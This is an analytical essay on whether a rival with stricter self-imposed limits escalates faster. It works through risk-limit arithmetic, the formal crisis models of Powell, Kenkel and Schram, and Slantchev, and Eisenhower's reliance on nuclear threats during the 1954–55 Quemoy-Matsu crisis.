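# Asymmetric red lines: does the more restrained rival escalate faster?

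## What red lines are, and why restraint is expected to slow escalation

A red line is a limit that one side in a contest treats as fixed. Governments use the term for acts they say they will never commit and outcomes they say they will never accept, and companies that compete over dangerous technology draw similar lines. Rivals seldom set the same limits. People usually expect the side with stricter limits to give way sooner and to be slower to escalate, meaning slower to move to a more dangerous kind or level of action. In some models and historical cases, however, the more restrained side takes greater risks, and takes them earlier. The question is when that happens and whether restraint causes it.

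Suppose that two nuclear powers, North and South, dispute a border province. North has made a no-first-use pledge, which means it promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. South has made no such pledge. North's leaders believe that their state would not survive losing the province, while South's leaders want it but could do without it. An observer could reasonably expect North to back down if they knew only about the pledge, or to fight, perhaps before South is ready, if they knew only what the province means to each side.

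### Two kinds of red line

North's pledge is a self-imposed limit, an act that an actor rules out for itself. The loss of the province is an intolerable outcome, a result that an actor will run great risks to prevent. People confusingly call both of these red lines, even though they can have opposite effects. A self-imposed limit takes away one of the actor's options, while the prospect of an intolerable outcome makes the remaining options, including very dangerous ones, look better than doing nothing.

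The same conviction can lead a government both to rule out certain acts and to find certain outcomes intolerable. A government that regards nuclear war as monstrous may refuse ever to start one, and may for the same reason refuse to live beside a rival with the means to win one. A horror of war also does not guarantee caution. In *Military Threats*, a book on how states use armed force to coerce one another, Slantchev observes that some things are worse than war and that leaders who are averse to war still risk it deliberately. So "more restrained" here means only that a rival rules out more acts, regardless of how many outcomes it finds intolerable.

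Not everything that a state refrains from doing is a red line. In *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) point out that escalation typically consists of relaxing restraint. An actor does something it could have done earlier but had held back from because it seemed dangerous, costly, premature, distasteful or unnecessary. A refusal should count as a limit only if it would survive a change in those calculations. If a state kept its bombers grounded because it didn't need them, that is poor evidence of what it would do in a more serious crisis.

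### The ladder and the brink

One of the two main ways strategists have pictured escalation is as a ladder, which the American strategist Herman Kahn used in *On Escalation* (2010), first published in 1965. His ladder has forty-four rungs, from ordinary cold-war friction to all-out nuclear war. According to the magazine Prospect, the lowest three include diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. Most of the rest involve the use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 Kahn still wrote as though escalation would probably run out of control. Prospect traces the ladder to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step.

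In extracts from his books compiled by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the escalation ladder a "methodological device" for listing a strategist's options and adds that no path up it is inevitable. He thought that fear of the other side reacting or overreacting usually does more to deter escalation than the drawbacks of the step itself. A state that convincingly rules out a reaction therefore removes part of what was holding its opponent back.

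Mazarr and colleagues list several faults in the ladder metaphor. Two rivals may not see the same rungs, may order them differently, and may disagree about which rung they are on. RAND's definition of escalation allows for this, since it requires only that one participant regard the threshold as significant. An earlier RAND study noted that "you cannot fall up a ladder," so the metaphor also makes escalation look easier to control than it is.

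The other picture, in which falling is central, grew out of a puzzle about threats. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, presents the puzzle as a small game. The victim of a threat can resist or comply, the threatener can accept or punish, and punishing usually hurts the threatener too. If the punishment is nuclear war, carrying it out is close to suicide, so the victim has good reason to doubt that the threatener would do it.

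The economist Thomas Schelling described a way to make a threat credible even when carrying it out would also be disastrous for the side making it. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines two people in a boat. One threatens to tip them both into the water unless the other rows, but the other does not believe him. He is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, because he then has to accept only some chance of drowning. Brinkmanship is the same tactic between states: one side raises a shared risk of disaster in the hope that the rival gives way first. Schelling therefore describes the brink as a curved slope that steepens toward the chasm, rather than a cliff edge where someone can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. A climber on that slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag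 down the rival who is roped to him. Schelling thought such risks were particularly useful to a side in danger of losing a limited war, because the less it can hold by local resistance, the more reason it has to rely on a danger to both sides.

Strategists call the slip accidental escalation, meaning a slide into the worst outcome that neither side chose but that their actions made likelier. Mazarr and colleagues reserve the term for true accidents, such as a collision between two countries' aircraft. They call escalation inadvertent when a state acts deliberately without knowing that the act crosses a threshold its opponent cares about. Either event can start the slide, as can the false alarms, mechanical failures and panics that Schelling lists.

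Dan Reiter, in *Brinkmanship* (2025), argues that states do not really behave this way. He finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that leaders in the Berlin, Taiwan Strait and Cuban crises tried to control the risk so that they could still choose between war and peace. The rarity of such wars is weaker evidence than it looks, because a run of small gambles would usually end without a war too. Schelling made the same point about a man who survives one round of Russian roulette. The evidence that leaders tried to reduce the risk is a stronger objection. Powell (2003) offers a partial answer in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. He argues that brinkmanship never required boldness, since a state may be very reluctant to raise the risk and still more reluctant to back down. This does not show that leaders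 created the danger on purpose, and Reiter's objection still holds in cases where they did not.

### How much risk is worth running

The arithmetic is the same whether the disaster would come by accident or by a rival's deliberate reply. Let W be what an actor gets from winning, C what it gets from conceding and D what it gets if disaster strikes, with W better than C and C better than D. Suppose that the actor can win for certain by holding firm, provided that disaster, which has probability r, does not strike first. Its expected payoff from holding firm is then

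(1 − r)W + rD

and conceding gives it C. Holding firm is the better choice while (1 − r)W + rD is greater than C, which rearranges to

r < (W − C) / (W − D).

The fraction on the right is the risk limit, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the actor still prefers holding firm to conceding. The numerator is what the actor gains by winning instead of conceding, and the denominator is the difference between its payoffs from winning and from catastrophe. Powell derives the same expression, written with costs instead of negative payoffs, and calls it the state's resolve.

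This example assumes for now that the province means as much to North as to South, so both rivals have W = 1 and C = 0. South puts disaster at D = −4, so its risk limit is 1/5, or 20 per cent. North fears nuclear war more, which is also why it made its pledge, and puts disaster at D = −19, so its limit is 1/20, or 5 per cent. North will therefore accept only a quarter of the risk that South will for the same prize. Schelling mentions a threat that exposes both sides to a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for every week of defiance. Under that threat, North would reach its limit after about five weeks and South after about twenty-two.

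If both sides know these figures, though, North should concede on the first day rather than hold out for five weeks. If it conceded after three weeks, it would have run a risk of disaster of about 3 per cent to end up, at best, with what it could have had at the start. Its expected payoff would be about −0.56, against 0 for conceding at once. Powell shows that, in general, a side that knows it is the less resolute one never escalates, even if it does not know how much less resolute it is. He compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are risks, the higher bidder wins, and both bidders run the risk bid by the lower. A bidder who is sure to lose therefore has no reason to enter.

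The standard expectation is that the horror of catastrophe that leads an actor to rule out some actions also lowers the risk it will accept, and that the actor with the lower limit yields. Kahn put it more bluntly, warning that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm is "likely to get a very bad bargain" (quoted in a review of his book in The New York Review of Books).

If the province is at stake again, and losing it is worth −9 to North instead of 0, North's limit becomes (1 + 9)/(1 + 19), or 50 per cent. South, whose limit is 20 per cent, should then give way, even though North's pledge and its aversion to war have not changed. Predicting from the pledge alone that North would yield is a mistake because it takes into account the cost of war (D) but not the cost of losing the province (C).

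Real rivals rarely know each other's limits. In Powell's account, crises happen only because of this uncertainty, as each side escalates in the belief that the other will probably fold. The risk limit is then a ceiling, and most actors stop far below it. In his main example, each state sees an even chance that the other's limit is 10 per cent or less, and a state whose own limit is 10 per cent ends up running a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. The limit is the risk a state would run if victory were certain, but under uncertainty a little more risk only somewhat improves its chance of winning. The state with the higher limit still presses harder, so this model is consistent with the standard expectation that restraint slows escalation, though other formal models contradict it.

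The payoffs in the formula are guesses about what other people are thinking, and Ellsberg thought that this made successful blackmail an art beyond the reach of logic. The formula also compares only two choices, holding firm and conceding, whereas a self-imposed limit may work by removing some of the means of holding firm. If it removes the small steps and leaves a large one, it can change what an actor does without changing the actor's risk limit.

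### Four meanings of "faster"

"Escalates faster" can mean at least four things. A side may move first, take a larger first step, raise the danger of its actions more quickly once it has begun, or add more total risk over the whole contest. The last measure counts only the risk from a side's own moves, because in brinkmanship both sides are exposed to the same danger.

A side can easily be slower on one of these measures and faster on another. Suppose South takes one small step a week for five weeks, and each step adds a 1 per cent risk of war. North does nothing for four weeks, then takes a single step that adds 10 per cent. An observer in the fourth week would have called North the slower side, but North took the larger first step, climbed more quickly and added about twice as much risk in all. Kahn criticised his own country for something similar. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes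 him as saying that Americans were unwilling to start using moderate force for limited aims and too willing, once committed, to use "extravagant and uncontrolled force". This is a strategist's generalisation, with no count of cases to support it.

The measures also require different evidence. Powell's model covers who challenges whom and the total risk, but not how fast a crisis escalates, because its states choose only when to quit and cannot change the speed. Speed can also mislead. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, the two sides drop out sooner and the risk they run stays the same. The size of single steps can mislead too. Mazarr and colleagues give the example of General Douglas MacArthur's advance to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, in late 1950. They treat the escalation that brought China into the Korean War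 as the cumulative result of a series of events, some of which may not have looked significant on their own.

### What to ask of each case

An actor that rules something out may later escalate for other reasons. Judging whether the restraint caused the escalation first requires knowing exactly what the actor ruled out, and whether that was a real limit or an option nobody wanted. A pledge with exceptions, or one that leaders privately expected to drop, is a weaker limit than its wording suggests.

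It also matters whether the rival believed in the limit. Restraint can embolden a rival only if the rival thinks it is real, but it can narrow the actor's own choices either way. If the rival did not believe the pledge, emboldenment cannot explain the escalation, but explanations based on the actor's narrower choices remain possible.

The next step is to record what the restrained side actually did on each of the four measures and compare it with what its rival did in the same contest. Threats, plans and deployments belong in the record, but a plan to strike early does not count as an early strike.

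The last question, what else could explain the behaviour, is usually the hardest. The cause may have been an intolerable outcome, as with North's province, or a weak army, an ally's demands, or new information. In Slantchev's example, an actor faces an ultimatum and will wait as long as it sees at least an even chance that its opponent will not attack. When a report makes an attack look more likely than not, the actor strikes first. Its value of waiting, meaning what it expects to get if it does not act now, has fallen, but its preferences and limits have not changed.

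## When the less resolved side runs the greater risk: the formal models

A government can more easily let a crisis continue if it can still make a last-resort threat later, while one that has renounced the threat may have to act early or lose. A hypothetical example with two decisions, one now and one later, shows how much this can matter.

Suppose that a government wants a prize worth V. If it acts now, there is a probability r that it sets off a catastrophe, which would cost it L. If it avoids catastrophe, it wins the prize with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. Acting is therefore worth (1 − r)qV − rL on average. If the government waits, it expects to get K, the value of waiting. Acting is the better choice as long as

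r < (qV − K) / (qV + L).

The fraction is the risk limit from the province dispute, except that the alternative is now to wait rather than concede, and success is only probable.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, the chance of winning it is 60 per cent and the catastrophe is worth −40. One government keeps the option of making a nuclear threat later, so waiting is worth 4 to it. Its risk limit is (6 − 4)/(6 + 40), or 4.3 per cent. A second government is identical except that it has ruled out nuclear threats, so waiting is worth 0 to it and its limit is 6/46, or 13 per cent. If the only way to act now carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, acting is worth 1.4 to both. The first government waits because waiting is worth more than that to it, and the second acts because waiting is worth less.

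Restraint has made the second government act sooner, but the example so far leaves out the fear of nuclear war that may explain the restraint. If the restrained government counts catastrophe as a loss of 140 instead of 40, its limit drops to 6/146, or 4.1 per cent, slightly below that of its unrestrained counterpart. It now turns down the 10 per cent gamble.

Giving up a later option raises a government's risk limit by making waiting less valuable, but the dread of catastrophe that often goes with restraint lowers the limit. With these figures, the two effects cancel out when the restrained government puts the loss from catastrophe at 132, a little over three times the unrestrained government's figure. Which effect is larger will differ from case to case.

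A pledge raises the risk limit only if it makes waiting less attractive. A government with a strong army or a reliable ally may lose little by renouncing nuclear threats. The pledge must also leave the government able to act now. If it weakens present action too, the chance of winning, q, falls along with K. Even then, with the catastrophe back at 40, q would have to drop from 60 to about 18 per cent before the restrained government became the more cautious of the two.

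Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose it offers no chance of the prize and a 10 per cent chance of the same catastrophe, so that K is −0.1L. The risk limit is then about 22 per cent when L is 40 and about 14 per cent when L is 140. However large L becomes, the limit never falls below 10 per cent, because even a government that cares about nothing but avoiding catastrophe will wait only if waiting looks safer than acting.

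### Contests of nerves

The example has a single decision-maker, whereas Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, analyse crises between two states. A Challenger decides whether to encroach on something a Defender holds. The Defender can respond with a limited step, which improves its settlement but risks accidental all-out war, or it can start all-out war deliberately. Only the Defender knows how bad such a war would be for it.

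In game theory, a player's types are the versions of it that its rival cannot tell apart. In their main analysis, Kenkel and Schram call a type more resolved only if it would do better, or less badly, in all-out war. This definition leaves out how much the state wants the prize and how much it would hate to concede.

In what they call a contest of nerves, every type loses the same amount by taking a given step, or loses nothing. Rocking Schelling's boat is the pure case, because anyone can do it and it only creates danger. In their numerical example, the prize is worth 1 and the Defender has two possible steps. The safer step carries a 5 per cent risk of war and otherwise secures 0.4 of the prize. The riskier step carries a 20 per cent risk and otherwise secures 0.75. War is worth −2 to the less resolved type and −1 to the more resolved type.

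The less resolved type expects 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.28 from the safer step and 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.20 from the riskier one, so it chooses the safer step. The more resolved type expects 0.33 from the safer step and 0.40 from the riskier one, so it chooses the riskier step. If the Challenger encroaches, it expects 0.52 against the safer response and 0 against the riskier one. It thinks the two are equally likely, so it encroaches, because its expected payoff of 0.26 is higher than the 0 it gets by staying put.

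Kenkel and Schram prove that the standard expectation holds for every contest of nerves. In any equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own), a more resolved Defender is at least as likely to end up at war as a less resolved one, and its expected payoff is at least as high (Proposition 1). If neither side would ever start all-out war on purpose, the more resolved Defender runs at least as much risk of accidental war and gets at least as good a settlement (Corollary 1).

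They can prove this without knowing who makes offers, in what order, or how much the two sides bluff. The method goes back to Jeffrey Banks's *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* (1990), which established the same pattern for crises without limited steps. In any equilibrium, no type can gain by copying another. Slantchev explains why this forces the stronger type to run more risk. A weak type that copied a strong one would get the strong type's better settlement, and only a higher chance of war, which hurts the weak type more, can deter it from doing so.

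The algebra is short. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the war payoffs of a less and a more resolved type, and let R₁ and R₂ be the risks of accidental war they run. Write down the condition that the first does not gain by copying the second, then the condition that the second does not gain by copying the first, and add the two. The settlements and the costs cancel, leaving

(R₂ − R₁)(θ₂ − θ₁) ≥ 0.

Since θ₂ is greater than θ₁, R₂ cannot be smaller than R₁.

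### Contests of capabilities

Many of the actions states take in crises are not boat-rocking. Western governments arm Ukraine because the weapons affect the war, and they accept some risk of a wider conflict as a side effect. Kenkel and Schram describe the Berlin airlift of 1948 in similar terms. They call these crises contests of capabilities, which differ formally from boat-rocking in that the cost of a step may depend on the Defender's resolve. For example, a state with secure communications and reliable bombers would fare better in a nuclear war and could probably also fight a conventional one at lower cost.

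The second example keeps the two steps, with the same risks and shares of the prize, but taking a step now reduces a type's payoff. The safer step reduces the less resolved type's payoff by 0.45 and the riskier one by 0.5. For the more resolved type, the reductions are 0.1 and 0.4. War is now worth −0.3 to the less resolved type and −0.1 to the more resolved type. The less resolved type therefore expects 0.38 − 0.015 − 0.45 = −0.085 from the safer step and 0.6 − 0.06 − 0.5 = 0.04 from the riskier one. Recomputing all the payoffs in both examples gives the following choices.

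| Example in Kenkel and Schram | Defender's type | Payoff, safer step | Payoff, riskier step | Risk of war it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest of nerves | Less resolved | 0.28 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Contest of nerves | More resolved | 0.33 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Contest of capabilities | Less resolved | −0.085 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Contest of capabilities | More resolved | 0.275 | 0.18 | 5% |

In the contest of capabilities, the less resolved type runs four times the risk that the more resolved type does. The more resolved type is better at everything, but especially at the small step, so it has little reason to go further. The less resolved type loses almost as much from a small step as from a large one, so it might as well take the large one. (A caption in the paper reverses these choices, but the payoffs and the accompanying text agree with the table.)

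The risk limit helps to explain the result. With everything else in the example fixed, the less resolved type would prefer the riskier step if its risk of war were below about 32 per cent. The more resolved type's limit is about 9 per cent. The actual risk is 20 per cent, so only the less resolved type prefers the riskier step. In the contest of nerves, the limits are 17 per cent for the less resolved type and 24 per cent for the more resolved type. The side with the higher risk limit still takes the greater risk in both cases, but the side that would suffer more in a war can have the higher limit because its safer option is worth so little. A low value of waiting has the same effect.

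Proposition 2 gives the general condition. Write c(h, θ) for the cost of step h to a type whose war payoff is θ, and R(h) for the risk of accidental war that the step creates. Let h₂ be a larger step than h₁, and θ₂ a more resolved type than θ₁. The risk of accidental war falls as resolve rises if

[c(h₂, θ₂) − c(h₁, θ₂)] − [c(h₂, θ₁) − c(h₁, θ₁)] > [R(h₂) − R(h₁)](θ₂ − θ₁)

for every such pair of steps in use and every such pair of types that settle. If the inequality points the other way throughout, risk rises with resolve, as in a contest of nerves.

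Each type bears an extra cost when it takes the larger step instead of the smaller one. The left-hand side is the more resolved type's extra cost minus the less resolved type's. The right-hand side is the additional risk of war multiplied by the gap between the two types' war payoffs. The less resolved type runs more risk when the types differ more in their extra costs than in how much the additional risk matters to them. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, so the condition holds easily. The proof is the same no-copying argument as before, except that the costs no longer cancel.

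The condition can hold for different reasons. In the example, the more resolved state is so good at small measures that it can stop there. Kenkel and Schram also suggest that a state may have spent so much preparing for total war that it has little left for anything less. North Korea, in their view, may be willing to raise the risk of nuclear war but has little ability to fight a conventional war, carry out limited airstrikes or impose sanctions. They treat the link between resolve and how easily a state can use limited measures as an empirical question whose answer varies from case to case, and they do not test it on historical data.

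### The reversal weakens as war gets worse

The second example assumes a rather mild war. The harm to the less resolved type is less than a third of the value of the prize, which is hard to reconcile with a nuclear exchange. That type would switch to the safer step if the war were worth less than about −1.13 to it. Both types would then run a 5 per cent risk, and the reversal would disappear.

The same problem arises for any restrained state that dreads war. In the first version of the province dispute, the province was worth 1 to both sides, and disaster was worth −19 to North and −4 to South, a gap of 15. For two steps whose risks differ by 15 percentage points, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.15 × 15 = 2.25. North would take the riskier step while South took the safer one only if moving up cost South at least 2.25 more than it cost North, which is more than twice the value of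 the province. If the risks differed by one percentage point, a cost difference of 0.15 would be enough.

A state that fears war far more than its rival might therefore still take the slightly more dangerous of two limited measures, but it would need an enormous cost advantage to take a much more dangerous one. This limits how far Kenkel and Schram's reversal can explain dramatic nuclear risk-taking by a restrained state, unless something besides the cost of the steps, such as an intolerable outcome, has also made its safer options unattractive.

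The theory also doesn't predict how large a reversal should be. Proposition 3 shows that the costs and risks determine only whether risk rises or falls with resolve. How quickly it rises or falls can vary almost without limit, depending on how the two sides bargain. Even this result is incomplete. The proof ensures that no type gains by copying another, but it doesn't ensure that every type prefers its settlement to deliberate war, a condition Kenkel and Schram leave for future work.

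Under Proposition 4, the pattern can also reverse for deliberate war, with less resolved Defenders starting all-out war while more resolved ones settle. This happens if each extra unit of war payoff reduces the loss a Defender takes from using a limited measure by more than the probability that the measure does not lead to accidental war. The less resolved state then finds the limited option too damaging and fights outright. This could matter for conventional wars, but hardly where all-out war means mutual destruction and neither side would choose it.

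As a check, Kenkel and Schram redefine resolve as the value that the Defender places on the prize. In a contest of nerves where war can start only by accident, the risk of war still rises with resolve. When war can also be deliberate, the total risk can rise and then fall as resolve increases. They construct a case in which a Defender who cares little about the prize settles safely, one who cares moderately goes to war for certain, and one who cares a great deal uses a costly limited measure and runs only the risk of war that the measure creates.

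In a 2025 conference abstract, also called *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Schram and Kenkel report the same findings. The main visible change is that "brinkmanship" has replaced "contests of nerves".

### When mobilising changes the balance of power

Slantchev also reaches a reversal, but for a different reason. Mobilising an army shows that a state is willing to fight and improves its chances if fighting starts. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), he argued that in crises where preparations shift the balance of power in this way, the general results linking a higher war payoff to a higher probability of war do not hold.

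His book *Military Threats* works through the consequences in a model where the defender's type is now how much it values the disputed prize. In one simulation, with the initial balance of power even, defenders who value the prize at less than about 15 per cent of the maximum give in and run no risk of war. Those between about 15 and 40 per cent all mobilise to the same extent and face roughly an 85 per cent chance of war. Above that, defenders mobilise more and the risk declines, because a larger army makes the rival less willing to fight. More generally in his model, defenders strong enough to compel the rival to give way run no risk of war.

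So the state at greatest risk of war is one that cares enough to resist but not enough to prepare on a scale that would make its rival back down. A restrained state might be in this position if its limits kept its preparations small, although Slantchev does not model self-imposed limits. A state that cares so little that it gives in at once avoids war, so even in this model less resolve does not always mean more risk.

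Slantchev also finds that a larger mobilisation is not always more dangerous. In another simulation, the challenger values the prize highly and the balance of power slightly favours the defender. A defender with only a minor interest has to mobilise more than twice as much as one with a vital interest to make the challenger give way. Both succeed without war, so an observer who compared only the size of their mobilisations would wrongly conclude that the less interested defender was more reckless.

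Wars in Slantchev's model are deliberate, while the limited steps in Kenkel and Schram's model create a risk of accidental war. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) combines these elements in a model where conventional arms affect both the balance of power and the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange.

### Powell's exceptions and the meaning of resolve

Powell had found exceptions to the standard expectation much earlier. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), he modelled a crisis under mutual assured destruction as a sequence of moves between states with incomplete information about each other. In this model, the state with weaker resolve sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolved adversary. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), he made each state uncertain of the other's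 resolve and found the stronger result that a state with greater resolve may be less likely to prevail and may expect a lower payoff. He concluded that it is misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

This need not contradict Proposition 1, which says that a more resolved Defender never expects to do worse in a contest of nerves, because the two results concern different quantities. Kenkel and Schram note that Powell's measure of resolve depends on the payoffs from winning, conceding and war, whereas theirs depends only on the payoff from war.

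The difference can explain the lower payoff. Suppose two states both get 1 from winning and −4 from disaster, but conceding is worth 0 to the first and −1 to the second. Their risk limits are 20 and 40 per cent, so the second is twice as resolved on Powell's definition, although the two are equally resolved on Kenkel and Schram's. If each state wins half of its crises and concedes the other half, with no disasters, the first averages 0.5 and the second averages 0. The second state is more resolved in Powell's sense because conceding is worse for it, which also lowers its average payoff.

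The lower chance of prevailing is harder to explain this way. Another difference that may matter is that Proposition 1 compares types within a single equilibrium, where the rival cannot tell them apart and so cannot treat them differently from the start. It does not cover cases where the rival knows that a state's resolve has changed, because the rival may then behave differently and a new equilibrium may result. Powell's findings also describe what can happen under some conditions, and he did not claim that resolve is usually a handicap.

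The choice of definition can decide which side counts as the less resolved. In the second version of the province dispute, where North cannot bear to lose, its risk limit is 50 per cent against South's 20. North is therefore the more resolved side on Powell's definition, but the less resolved on Kenkel and Schram's, since disaster is still worse for North than for South. If North then takes the greater risk, the less resolved side in Kenkel and Schram's sense has escalated further, but this means only that the side with more to fear from war also had more to lose by conceding. Kenkel and Schram's own reversal is more interesting because both types want the same prize, and the difference comes from what each can do short of all-out war.

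### What the models leave out

None of these models contains an absolute prohibition, meaning an act that a state will not commit whatever the payoffs. Kenkel and Schram's Defender dislikes some steps more than others but would take any of them for a large enough payoff, and either side can always force a war. One could approximate a prohibition by giving the restrained type an extremely large penalty for the forbidden step. If that step is the large one, the restrained type stays with the small one and the standard expectation holds.

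A state that forbids itself a small step but leaves a larger one open is pushed towards the larger step, because it has no other way left to resist. For instance, a government might refuse to assassinate a rival's officials but be prepared to invade. Kenkel and Schram's model cannot represent this case even approximately, because it assumes that for every type a larger step costs at least as much as a smaller one. The invented example at the start comes closer, because the restrained government loses a later option and keeps a present one, but the example fixes the value of waiting at zero instead of deriving it from the rival's behaviour.

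The models also don't let both sides choose how fast to escalate. In Kenkel and Schram's model, only the Defender's steps create a risk of accidental war. The Challenger can choose how much to encroach, but encroachment itself adds no such risk. In Kilgour and Zagare's *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (2007), both sides can escalate. After the Challenger starts a conflict, the Defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate, and the Challenger can then escalate in turn. But the players choose only whether to take a fixed step, not how large it is or how quickly the danger grows.

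Powell left the speed of a crisis out of his 2003 auction model because it would have made the mathematics far harder, but he thought the question worth pursuing. A state that expects to win at the current level of fighting wants to reduce the risk of events getting out of control, so it should want to slow the crisis down. By the same reasoning, its opponent should want to speed it up, and an opponent that has also given up its later options has even less reason to wait.

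## Eisenhower's New Look: avoiding ground wars by threatening nuclear ones

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, American troops had been fighting in Korea for two and a half years. His administration wanted to avoid another large ground war and planned to do so by threatening to use nuclear weapons, a defence policy it called the New Look. The policy resembles the case that Kenkel and Schram's model cannot represent, in which a state gives up a smaller step and keeps a larger one.

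### The price of another Korea

Much of the argument was about money. In October 1953 Eisenhower told his advisers that Americans would make sacrifices for defence for two or three years, but that no eloquence could persuade them to do so indefinitely (US State Department, Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1953). He feared that permanent readiness for war would lead to government control of the economy, and said the country could "lick the whole world" if it were willing to adopt Hitler's system.

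At the end of the month the National Security Council (1953) adopted the policy paper NSC 162/2. The armed forces were to emphasise the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage", while allies would supply most of the ground troops to counter local attacks. In any hostilities, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". American troops would stay in Europe and the Far East for the time being, because a major withdrawal would alarm the allies.

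The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, objected to the word "emphasis". Admiral Robert Carney said it was unwise to put all the eggs in one basket, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 168th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Eisenhower overruled them, saying that deterring a war was even more important than winning one. Yet NSC 162/2 acknowledged that as general war became more devastating for both sides, the threat of it would be less useful against local aggression.

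The paper also left unclear when the weapons would be used. Three weeks earlier, Eisenhower had told the Chiefs to count on them in a general war but not to plan on them in "minor affairs". NSC 162/2 made no such distinction, and the State and Defense Departments disagreed about what it meant. Under Secretary of State Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, took it as permission to plan on having nuclear weapons, while the president would still decide case by case whether to use them. On that reading, commanders could build their forces around weapons that the president might refuse to release.

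Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presented the policy to the public in January 1954. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) argued that if enemies could choose the time, place and method of fighting, the United States would have to prepare for war in the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new. Security already cost over $50 billion a year. He wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost", and said the government would depend mainly on its capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". The policy became known as massive retaliation, but it was less clear what it committed the country to. By March, according to *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), an essay reproduced by the website Teaching American History, Eisenhower had denied that the doctrine was new, while Dulles had again called it new, but in more modest terms.

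### What losing a middle option does

The risk limit shows why such a policy could be dangerous. Suppose that a state can concede, fight a conventional war that is worth M to it on average, or use nuclear weapons, which bring victory unless disaster strikes first. While the conventional option exists, using nuclear weapons is the best choice only if the probability of disaster satisfies

r < (W − M) / (W − D).

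In the first version of the province dispute, North could only hold firm or concede, and it would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. A conventional option worth 0.8 would have lowered that limit to 1 per cent. A state that gives up such an option will therefore accept five times the risk, even though it fears nuclear war as much as before.

If using nuclear weapons carries a 3 per cent risk of disaster, the state will now use them. If the risk is 10 per cent, it will concede, whereas before it would have fought a conventional war. Losing the conventional option can therefore push a state towards either nuclear use or concession.

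### Quemoy and Matsu, 1954–55

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had retreated to Taiwan, which Americans then called Formosa, after losing the Chinese civil war in 1949. They still held several small islands close to the mainland, including Quemoy and the Matsu group. In September 1954, Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy.

Most of the Joint Chiefs wanted to defend the islands. Admiral Arthur Radford, their chairman, thought the United States could protect Matsu without hitting the mainland, but not Quemoy. He proposed bombing Chinese airfields as soon as Washington knew that an air attack on Quemoy was coming. Eisenhower answered that this would be war and that he could be impeached for starting it without Congress, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 214th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954). If the country did attack China, he was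 "firmly opposed to any holding back like we did in Korea". Rejecting a limited war with China left him with a much larger war or none. For the moment he chose to avoid war, and backed a study of Dulles's idea of taking the dispute to the United Nations.

A memorandum from that month in Dulles's papers, also published by the Office of the Historian, contains the prediction that a commitment to defend Quemoy would probably lead the United States to use atomic weapons first. By March 1955 Dulles was ready to accept this. On 6 March he told Eisenhower that defending the islands would require atomic weapons, and Eisenhower agreed, according to the historian Bevin Alexander, in *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*

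Four days later Dulles told the National Security Council that the country might need to use atomic weapons "within the next month or two". He considered them the only effective weapons against Chinese airfields, railways and gun positions. If public opinion ruled them out, he said, the government would have to revise its entire military programme and develop separate conventional and nuclear forces. Radford added that the Chiefs had built the whole military structure on the assumption that they would use atomic weapons, and that they had too few air bases to attack China effectively without them. These remarks, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), are the most direct evidence that officials were moving towards a nuclear option because they lacked a conventional one.

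Dulles said publicly on 15 March that the government was seriously considering atomic weapons for the islands, and Eisenhower said the next day that they could be used "as you would use a bullet", as RealClearHistory's *Nuclear Brinksmanship in Taiwan Strait* (2016) recounts. The National Security Archive's *Discussion with the Secretary* (1955) records that a State Department official privately corrected Dulles on the effects of small atomic weapons. The official told him that any ground-level burst would produce some local fallout, including in the attacks on airfields that Dulles had suggested. On 28 March, Dulles said that he did not know what the Chiefs had planned, though he assumed that their plans for China included nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955).

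A U.S. Air Force memorandum dated three days later, transcribed online as *Capabilities of Entire USAF Considering Atomic vs H.E. Weapons* (1955), gives an idea of how limited the middle option of conventional bombing was. The planners listed 150 targets and estimated that 150 atomic sorties could destroy them. Keeping the same targets out of action for thirty days with conventional bombs would take 74,755 sorties. About three quarters of these would be against airfields, because the Chinese could repair them within a day. The conventional campaign would require 23 wings of fighter-bombers and twenty new bases. The Air Force had four suitable wings within reach and only about eighteen combat-ready ones worldwide.

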